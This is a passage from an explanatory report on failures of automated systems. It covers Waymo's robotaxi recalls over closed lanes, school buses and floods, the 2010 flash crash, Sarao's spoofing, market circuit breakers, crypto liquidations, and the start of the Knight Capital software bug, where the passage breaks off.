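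The two faults call for different repairs. As an invented example, suppose the planning program gives every possible path a cost and picks the cheapest. A lorry drifts towards the car, so staying in the lane costs 10. Moving into the next lane costs 2 if that lane is open and 100 if it is closed. If the software puts the probability of a closure at *q*, the expected cost of moving is:

2 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q* = 2 + 98*q*

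The car moves if this is less than 10, which happens when *q* is below about 8%. It stays where it is unless it fails to recognise the cones, in which case it drives between them.

If the designers had set the penalty for a closed lane at only 8, the penalty for moving would always be less than 10, and the car would drive through the cones even when it correctly identified the lane as closed.

| Cost of entering a closed lane | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Expected cost of moving | What the car does |
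|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95.1 | Stays |
| 100 | 1% | 3.0 | Moves |
| 8 | 95% | 7.7 | Moves |

Overestimating the danger from the lorry has the same effect as setting the penalty for the closed lane too low. If the penalty for staying were 200, the car would move in all three cases.

A total ban on crossing a line of cones would sometimes be wrong, because a good driver swerves through the cones if a lorry is about to hit the car and the closed lane is empty. The designers therefore have to weigh the danger of being hit against the danger of entering the closed lane. A weighting that gives the right answer in nearly all traffic can fail beside a work zone, where workers on foot may be just out of sight. Waymo's remedy gave work zones more priority over other hazards. If engineers raise that priority too far, the car will stay beside a lorry it should avoid.

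A driver sees a row of cones as a line, but software that lists each cone as a separate object may find gaps wide enough for a car. This may explain why robotaxis drove in closed lanes, though Waymo's report isn't detailed enough to confirm it. The problem resembles Koopman's example of the person holding a stop sign, in which every object is familiar but the meaning depends on how they are arranged.

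A car that has entered a closed lane without detecting the closure has an empty lane ahead and no obvious reason to slow down. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance "and it sped up". The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

### Gaps in the June repair

The new software was better at recognising freeway work zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. When the car does slow down, it helps a great deal, because stopping from 35 mph takes less than a third of the distance it takes from 65 mph. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

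Most of the repair still works only if the car detects the work zone. Until it does, neither the extra priority for work zones nor the rule to slow down inside them has any effect. Information about planned closures is a useful second source because it doesn't rely on the car's sensors. But it covers only closures that somebody planned and reported, and a crew may start late or close a different lane.

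The traffic break on Interstate 280 shows another gap in the repair. According to the June report, the update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding traffic for debris, and no construction zone was involved, so on a literal reading the repair did not apply. Engineers had improved the response to police cars in construction zones, where their cars had encountered them in the spring.

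New incidents followed each repair. In April, after cars had missed signs on ramps, Waymo made changes to improve its response to freeway closures. In May the cars entered through gaps between cones instead. The June software addressed both cones and signs, but eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins reports that the update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions.

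The June repair may have helped, even though incidents fell only from 13 in 38 days in the spring to 11 in 40 days in the later filing. By then the fleet had grown by 16% and freeway service had spread to Austin. More importantly, Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. If they met three times as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, the software had improved a lot but was still not good enough.

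A quiet spell after a repair is also weak evidence that it worked. The November filing counts incidents from 1 October. Suppose the 64 days between the return in late July and that date were clean. Before the May pause, the report lists three bad days in about six months of freeway service, or one every 61 days. (Counting days makes more sense than counting cars, because cars that fail on the same day probably share a cause.) If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 64 clean days in a row would still be:

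e^(−64/61) ≈ 35%

By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about six months without a bad day to show with 95% confidence that bad days had become less frequent. This assumes the same amount of freeway driving throughout, so a company that brings its cars back gradually would need longer.

### The police officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the recall followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

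This resembles the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. In both cases the car had already received the information it needed but stopped using it when the view changed. At an ordinary junction, a car is mostly right to act on what its sensors currently detect, since other drivers move on and lights change. But an officer's instruction remains in force until the officer changes it, even when the car can't see the officer.

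Waymo finished updating its cars for this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A repair that only extended the car's memory by a few seconds would fail when a longer line of lorries went past. One that kept the instruction until an officer withdrew it would cover more cases, but a car might then wait for an officer who had left, so engineers would need a rule for that as well.

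### Flooded streets

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept driving. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that could do the same on faster roads.

Better sensors would probably not have prevented this, because the car had detected the danger but responded wrongly. Slowing down is right for most water on a road, because most of it is shallow and stopping in a fast lane can cause a collision from behind. But a car cannot safely drive at any speed through floodwater deep enough to carry it away.

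Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain the same day, changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. The software's response to deep water did not change while engineers worked on a final remedy. The freeway ban Waymo imposed on itself in November is also a repair that limits where the cars drive.

A company can impose restrictions like these quickly, without fully understanding the fault, but someone has to know in advance where the danger will be. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits were apparently too narrow. They targeted faster roads at times of elevated risk, but water can also collect on a slow street after an unexpected storm.

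### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a design rule that Waymo's cars should not hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

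The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software began to wrongly register the cars as blocking buses. Neither part was obviously faulty. An engineer who tested the new predictions only for accuracy might have missed the problem, because it appeared only when another part of the program used them.

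Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected systems received it between 5 and 17 November. The fix stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from the earlier behavior, and issued a formal recall in December.

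The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations, including one in which the car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Austin counted five violations in November and one on 1 December, CBT News reported in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have received the update, but the 1 December violation happened two weeks after Waymo had finished installing it.

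The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter whether it had done so or planned to. The restriction would have resembled those for floods, except that school timetables are much easier to predict than storms.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance. A worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* also attributes this to the worker's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is investigating this and other incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

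The November 2025 fix could have worked perfectly without preventing this, because it changed when a waiting car would move out of the way, and here the car waited correctly until a person gave it bad information. Engineers could instead make the car stay put whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker answers. That would prevent this mistake, but it would leave a car stuck whenever its sensors falsely detected an extended arm, which is one of the situations remote staff are there to resolve.

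The drivers of the five other vehicles had a full view of the bus and made the same illegal move as the robotaxi, which complicates the comparison with people. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But NHTSA wants to know whether the repair worked, and a high rate of violations among human drivers doesn't show that it did.

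In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The remedy may have failed to correct the courtesy rule, or the cars in the later incidents may have passed buses for other reasons, such as the answer in Austin. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, since they determine whether the remedy needs correcting or a separate repair is needed.

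Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. It suggests that, a year after the original fix, Waymo may have largely fixed this problem through several rounds of changes.

### One update for the whole fleet

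These cases make software repairs look worse than they are, because recalls and news reports concentrate on repairs that failed. When a repair works, every car gets it, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately to stay out of a coned-off lane, and new drivers start from nothing every year.

Waymo's changes take different amounts of time to reach its whole fleet. It applied its flood restrictions to every car on the day of the incident. The school bus fix took 12 days to reach every car, and the June freeway software took 13. The update for hand signals took about seven weeks, from mid-September to 6 November. A gradual release leaves some cars with the old fault for longer, and Waymo recorded the last of its 12 school bus citations on 14 November, three days before the fix had reached every car. But a gradual release also limits how many cars receive a faulty update before someone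 notices the fault.

The August 2025 release shows why that precaution matters. It improved the software's predictions, but in doing so made an old rule harmful throughout the driverless fleet, whereas a human driver who develops a bad habit endangers only the people near one car. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers did not identify the cause until October.

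A repair that ties a rule to particular signs, cones or locations will cover the recorded scenes and little else. A broader rule, such as keeping out of any lane that somebody appears to have closed, would also cover closures that nobody has recorded. But it would cause more unnecessary stops, for example when a cone has fallen off a lorry. Those stops are also dangerous on a freeway, and companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. Engineers under time pressure will therefore tend towards the narrower rule, since they can show that it fixes the recorded scene without affecting anything else.

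They can test for this before release by taking a recorded closure and moving the cones, removing a sign, replacing the arrow board with a police car, or changing the lane from which the car approaches. They can also keep some incidents out of the repair and use them only as a test. This is difficult with so few incidents, because the 13 spring entries came from only three days. Cars that failed on the same evening may have met the same closure, in which case keeping two of them for the test adds little.

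### Waymo's position and the public record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall. It told the press that its recalls were voluntary and "standard steps" in refining its technology. The company argues that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

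The absence of collisions is some evidence of safety. The cars could presumably still detect people and obstacles inside the work zones, so a car in a closed lane was probably less dangerous than a driver who had fallen asleep there. But with only 11 entries, the calculation behind the rule of three puts the upper bound on the collision rate at 24%. The June report mentions no collision among the 13 earlier entries either, and including them lowers the bound to about 12%. That would still be far too high at freeway speed with workers on foot. A good crash record on ordinary streets is weak evidence about this danger, because it includes no freeway work zones.

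Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from Waymo's filings. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near misses involving AI, has a single record for all 13 spring events, based on the June recall report, so counting its records would understate the number of failures. News of the DMV's order took six days to come out, and the hand-signal crash in May led to a public recall only in November. The Highway Patrol told reporters it had not been in contact with Waymo about the car on Interstate 280.

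To regain access to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Until then, it can keep testing there with a specialist behind the wheel ready to take over, which will expose its software to more closures. The June software had presumably passed Waymo's tests on the spring closures before release, so the DMV would learn more from a test on closures the engineers had not used for the repair.

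## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs reacting to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. No news explained either movement. The trading programs mostly faced conditions that other trading programs had created, whereas most of the surprises in the driving cases came from things on the street, such as a row of cones or a dark traffic light.

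The times and figures below come mainly from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares.

### From a nervous market to a five-second halt

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-Mini. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, which was about $55,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall.

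Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, wanted that protection for shares it already owned, so it decided to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale of this kind, it had combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a single algorithm, which was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes.

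| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Worries about Greek debt push the euro down, and pauses in single shares become more frequent |
| 2:30 p.m. | Offers to buy E-Minis have shrunk by 55% since the early morning, to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
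| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| From about 2:45 p.m. | Many buyers of single shares withdraw |
| 2:51 p.m. | The program completes its sale |
| 3:00 p.m. | Most shares are back at normal prices |

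High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers of the program's contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then began to sell. Other firms bought E-Minis and at the same time sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, to profit from the price difference between the two markets. This trading, called arbitrage, supported the futures price but spread the fall to the share market.

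In the last seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts to one another. They accounted for about half of all trading but bought only about 200 contracts more than they sold. When the exchange halted trading, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

### How a volume rule speeds up its own selling

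Linking sales to volume is sensible on most days. Heavy trading usually means that many investors want to buy, so a seller whose orders make up a small, fixed share of the volume should not move the price much. The rule fails when the same few firms keep trading the same contracts, because volume then rises without any new buyers who want to hold them.

As a simplified example, suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute for their own reasons. The program sells *s* contracts in one minute, and fast traders resell each of them *k* times before the minute is over. The total volume is then *B* + (1 + *k*)*s*, and the program's sales in the next minute are:

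*s*′ = 0.09 × [*B* + (1 + *k*)*s*]

If 0.09 × (1 + *k*) is below 1, sales settle at a steady rate:

*s* = 0.09*B* / [1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)]

With *B* at 10,000 contracts a minute, the outcome depends heavily on how often the fast traders resell.

| Resales of each contract | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 |
| 3 | 1,406 |
| 6 | 2,432 |
| 9 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Never settle, and grow by more than 17% a minute |

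If each contract is resold more than about ten times, every contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one in the following minute. This is a feedback loop, in which a program's output changes its later input. The program sells faster even though the investor hasn't changed its mind and the number of people who want to own the contracts hasn't grown.

The 27,000 contracts that changed hands just before the halt would have raised the program's target for the next minute by up to 2,430 contracts, although high-frequency traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

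The loop only partly explains the fall, which depended on a shortage of buyers as well as on the program's speed. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or 2,700 a minute. It then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 6,700 a minute, but by then buyers had returned and the price was rising.

If Waddell & Reed had set a minimum price, telling the program to stop after a fall of, say, 2%, it would have broken the loop before the worst seconds. But an investor selling to protect itself against a fall has a reason not to set such a limit, because the program would stop just as the protection became more valuable. Slower selling has a similar drawback. The choice looks much worse on 6 May because the order book was already thin when the program started.

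### Programs that worked and a market that did not

Each of the main participants followed a sensible rule, and the regulators did not trace the crash to a broken program.

| Participant | Rule | Purpose | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Sell 9% of recent volume | Avoid moving the price | Sold faster as others resold contracts |
| High-frequency traders | Keep holdings small | Limit losses | Sold when buyers were scarce |
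| Arbitrage firms | Buy the cheaper market, sell the dearer one | Profit from price gaps | Spread the fall from futures to shares |
| Market makers in shares | Pause after a large price move | Guard against bad data and unknown news | Removed many buy offers at once |
| Small investors with stop-loss orders | Sell if the price falls to a set level | Cap a loss | Added sales as buyers left |

Pauses by market makers caused most of the strangest prices. When one firm stops trading, it makes little difference because others continue to buy. But if many firms pause at similar thresholds, one large price fall stops them all at once. This is a common-cause failure, like the one during San Francisco's power cut, when hundreds of robotaxis needed the same kind of help at the same time.

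People then had to decide whether to restart the programs. They checked whether the prices were real, how much their firms had lost and whether their systems could handle the traffic. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they hadn't heard about it yet. Some firms went back to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others left the market. Human caution therefore caused part of the collapse in individual shares.

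Market makers had to keep some offer in the order book at all times, so many left stub quotes, which are offers at prices so extreme that nobody expected to trade at them. When the real offers disappeared, orders to buy or sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to a passage quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Some buyers paid as much as $100,000 for a share.

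More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

Cancelling trades made at absurd prices would protect investors, but the prospect of cancellation also discouraged trading by the firms that could have corrected those prices. Suppose a market maker buys a $40 share for $15 and sells it for $30. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was more than 60% below $40, but lets the sale stand. The firm now owes a share it does not have and must buy one for $40, so its apparent profit of $15 becomes a loss of $10. During the crash, nobody knew how far off a price had to be for the exchanges to cancel a trade.

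### How much the large order explains

The regulators' account starts with Waddell & Reed's order, and the trading figures suggest it played a large part in the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors building up or reducing lasting positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while similar investors bought only about 50,000. Without the 35,000 contracts the program sold, sales would have been around 45,000, slightly less than purchases. This assumes everyone else would have traded as they did, which is doubtful because the falling price affected their decisions too.

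Waddell & Reed's order was unusual for its size, and more so for its speed. The regulators found only two single-day sales as large in the E-Mini in the previous 12 months, one of them a slower sale by Waddell & Reed itself. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, by contrast, says that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

Sources also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. The market data firm Nanex argues that it only placed offers in the order book and waited for buyers to accept them, which puts less pressure on the price than selling at once to waiting buyers. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the seller's own trading data, found that half of its sell orders were offers of this kind and half were orders to sell at the market price. Their evidence is more direct, and it indicates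 that the program sold more aggressively than Nanex believes, but less so than if it had sold all 75,000 contracts immediately.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-Mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and concluded that a large order in an unsettled market is enough to explain the data. In their simulation, this combination produces a crash without any news, and a crash becomes more likely as fast traders who use up liquidity increase relative to slower investors. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, though other mechanisms might produce the same result.

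Their comparison with 9 August 2011 shows that heavy computer traffic in a nervous market is not enough to cause a flash crash. The exchange handled more messages that day than ever before, the market was under similar stress, and prices followed much the same path in the afternoon but did not suddenly collapse.

A large sale can coincide with a fall in prices even without modern high-speed trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 order with several earlier sales, including the French bank Société Générale's sale of a rogue trader's futures in January 2008.

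### What the high-frequency traders did

The best evidence about the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017). They had confidential records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They first looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never held a large position for long. They classified the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

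They then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, using the three days before the crash as a baseline. The market makers' pattern changed during the fall, but the tests detected no change in the high-frequency traders' pattern.

High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. Waddell & Reed wanted to sell 75,000. The traders and market makers could hold contracts briefly until an investor arrived, but they had never been able to absorb an order of this size. The liquidity they appeared to provide on ordinary days depended on being able to sell quickly to someone else.

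Market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the halt, whereas high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 while the price was still falling, far fewer than the 80,000 that longer-term investors sold. High-frequency traders probably did more harm in other ways. Their trades with one another raised the volume that the selling program followed, and they often used up the last offers at a price.

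Kirilenko and colleagues measured the second effect by looking at the last 100 contracts traded before the best buying price fell. High-frequency traders normally made about 34% of the sales to waiting buy offers. Their share rose to 55% just before the price fell and dropped to 15% just after. The pattern on 6 May was similar. It fits a strategy called quote sniping, in which a fast trader sees that a price is about to change and trades against slower firms' old offers before those firms can withdraw them.

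Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2014 draft that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the abstract of the published 2017 paper, they claimed only that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The later claim is easier to defend, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other and the statistics cannot separate cause from effect.

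The programs' unchanged trading pattern counts against the theory that they panicked or malfunctioned, but it is a weak defence of them. A strategy that does no harm with thousands of buyers in the order book can do a great deal when there are few, just as keeping to 65 mph becomes dangerous in sudden fog. The E-Mini market had no rule that obliged anyone to keep buying.

### Navinder Sarao's false orders

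In 2015 the American authorities accused a second seller, Navinder Sarao, who traded alone from London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. A large false sell order makes supply look greater than it is, so others lower their prices and the spoofer can buy cheaply.

Sarao's main program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. On 6 May it ran for nearly four and a half hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but sold only 81 contracts. The false orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell offers in the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao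 to Pay* (2016).

These orders could plausibly have helped cause the crash, because many trading programs count the orders on each side of the book and become more willing to sell when the sell side is heavier. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Sarao admitted to distorting prices in this way on many days and to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the book on 6 May.

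However, Sarao is unlikely to have been the main cause. The program's orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. The court order covers more than 800 days on which Sarao traded and 3,653 uses of the program, yet there was only one crash of this kind. While the program was active, the price of the E-Mini fell by slightly more than one step (a quarter of an index point) on average, but it fell by more than 200 steps in the four and a half minutes before the halt.

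Aldrich and colleagues compared order imbalances far from the best price with later price movements and found almost no relationship. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, but they could not rule out that a program monitoring such imbalances withdrew from the market because of them.

Sarao's admission doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He made it as part of a settlement that also prohibits him from publicly denying its findings, and he admitted contributing to an imbalance, which is a weaker claim than causing a crash that would not otherwise have happened. The order required him to pay over $38 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), prosecutors later asked the judge not to impose more prison time because Sarao had helped them identify other market cheats, and the judge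 sentenced him to a year of home detention.

### When prices in different markets came apart

The same shares traded on a dozen American exchanges and on private trading venues. Arbitrage normally makes these behave as one market, because a firm that sees a share for $40.00 on one exchange and $40.10 on another buys on the first and sells on the second. This lets a large seller on one exchange draw on buyers everywhere, but if arbitrage stops, the seller has only the buyers on that exchange.

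Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that this happened on 6 May. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices on different exchanges stopped matching before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to collapse. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought E-Minis for over 1% less than the price at which others were offering to buy SPY. The two track the same index, so this was an unusually large profit to leave untaken.

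By their estimate, Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of its order, by selling in a market that had become cut off. This made the firm, which many people blamed for the crash, one of its larger victims.

In interviews with regulators, arbitrage firms reported buying E-Minis and selling shares during the fall. This is consistent with the argument if the firms were active at first but could not keep up as the gap widened. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Broken arbitrage also explains the depth of the fall better than its beginning, because a price gap between two markets doesn't explain why either had so many sellers.

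On the available evidence, a large and fast order in a thin market best explains how the crash started. The fast traders' small holdings and the failure of arbitrage help explain why the price fell so far. Sarao's orders may have made the order book look worse, but the case that the crash would not have happened without them is weak. Researchers cannot rerun the afternoon with one of these factors removed, and they have never had access to the trading programs themselves.

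### Why a five-second pause may have worked

A Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard called Stop Logic halted the E-Mini. Many traders leave orders that sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Stop Logic checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points, which was less than 0.6% at the time. If so, the exchange stops all trades for five seconds, during which traders can still add, change or cancel orders. Trading then reopens with an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders.

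The E-Mini had lost over 5% before the safeguard responded. It did not respond earlier because it detects sudden chains of stop orders, and much of the fall was a series of smaller movements.

A person cannot study the market in five seconds, but programs can send new offers in that time. During the pause, selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew. The price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, even though the large seller kept selling. The regulators took this as evidence that a halt can give traders and programs time to reassess.

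Another possibility, raised by Aldrich and colleagues, is that traders withdrew because they could not trust the data and came back when they could tell which prices were old. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and the recovery followed. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think that delays were the main cause. Because there was only one halt and one recovery, a few seconds apart, the data cannot show how much the halt contributed.

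### Circuit breakers and price bands

The crash on 6 May did not trigger any of the American share market's market-wide circuit breakers, so regulators added one for individual shares within weeks. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

The weakness of this rule is that a pause begins only after a trade has happened at a bad price. Limit up-limit down, the system that replaced the pauses from 2013, prevents the trade itself. Exchanges work out a share's average price over the last five minutes and refuse trades outside a band around it. For a large company the band is normally 5% each way. If the average is $40, nobody can sell below $38, so an order that would have hit a stub quote at one cent has to wait. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

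Bands are also better suited to very fast crashes. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in single shares between 2006 and 2011 that lasted less than a second and a half, too short for a person to intervene. They counted a crash when the price moved down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8%. The count doesn't show that programs were reacting to one another, because one large order can move the price in the same way when few other orders are waiting. Most such movements are also too small to reach a 5% band.

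### The test of 24 August 2015

The new system had its hardest early test on Monday 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen steeply overnight, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades, but they also set off far more trading pauses than anyone had planned for. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds.

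Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund owns a collection of shares, and its own units also trade on an exchange. Market makers keep the price of a unit close to the value of the collection by trading one against the other. That morning, trading in many of the shares had not opened or was paused, so market makers could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves by selling the shares it held. They offered less for the units or stopped buying them. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

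Repeated pauses do not limit the total fall in a price either. Exchanges doubled the price bands in the first 15 minutes of the day, so a large fund's price could fall by 10% before each pause. If it fell that far three times, reopening each time at the lower price, it would end at 0.9³, or about 73%, of its starting price.

The market-wide circuit breaker would have stopped all trading at once and spared market makers this problem, but the S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% needed to trigger it. Pausing one share helps when the trouble is confined to that share. When a whole market is falling, pausing shares at different times removes prices that programs need to value the rest. Exchanges later changed their rules so that a share stays paused until an auction produces a price within set limits, which widen step by step.

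### Forced sales of cryptocurrency, October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets still had no shared circuit breaker when they crashed on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within a day, exchanges' programs had forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, more than in any earlier episode. That figure, from the data firm CoinGlass, is probably too low because some exchanges publish only part of their forced sales.

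These customers had been trading with borrowed money. Somebody who puts up $10 can hold $100 worth of bitcoin, but a 10% fall in the price wipes out the deposit. The exchange's program sells the bitcoin shortly before that point so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. The sale lowers the price, which brings other customers closer to the point where the program sells their bitcoin too.

An invented example shows when this runs out of control. Suppose every fall of 1% forces $100 million of sales, and sales of that size lower the price by another 0.6%. A first fall of 1% leads to further falls of 0.6%, 0.36% and so on. The total is:

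1% / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%

If half of the buyers leave, the same sales lower the price by 1.2%. Each round is then larger than the one before, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive or no indebted positions are left to close. These programs sell more when the price falls, whereas Waddell & Reed's program sold more when volume rose. Their feedback loop is more direct because it doesn't need fast traders to pass contracts back and forth.

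Some exchanges also used a last resort called auto-deleveraging. If an exchange cannot sell a failed position for enough to cover the loss, and its reserve fund cannot make up the difference, its program closes the positions of customers on the winning side. This keeps the exchange solvent, but it can remove a careful customer's protection against losses. A trader who owns $100 of a coin and has bet $100 on its fall is protected whichever way the price moves. If the exchange closes the bet in the middle of a crash, the trader still owns the coin but is no longer protected, and so has a good reason to sell it.

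A halt would not have been a simple remedy, because cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many separate exchanges. If one exchange stops, its customers can still sell elsewhere, and borrowers still owe their debts while the price moves on other markets. Requiring larger deposits would weaken the loop before a crash begins. A customer who puts up $50 for a $100 position can survive a fall of nearly half, but exchanges that demand such large deposits would lose business to those that lend more freely.

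## Knight Capital, 2012: old code switched on by mistake

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The market was ordinary that day, and the trouble came from a function in Knight's own software that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In the flash crash two years earlier, by contrast, trading programs had mostly worked as designed but reacted badly to one another in a volatile market.

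Most of the detail comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### A loop that never ended

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into small ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router had once included a function called Power Peg, which in simplified form worked like this:

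```
filled = 0
while filled < shares the customer ordered:
    send a small order to the market
    filled = filled + shares just traded
```

If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and each small order was for 100, the loop ran ten times and stopped. Knight later stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step, the last line above, to an earlier part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without that line, "filled" stays at zero and the loop never ends.

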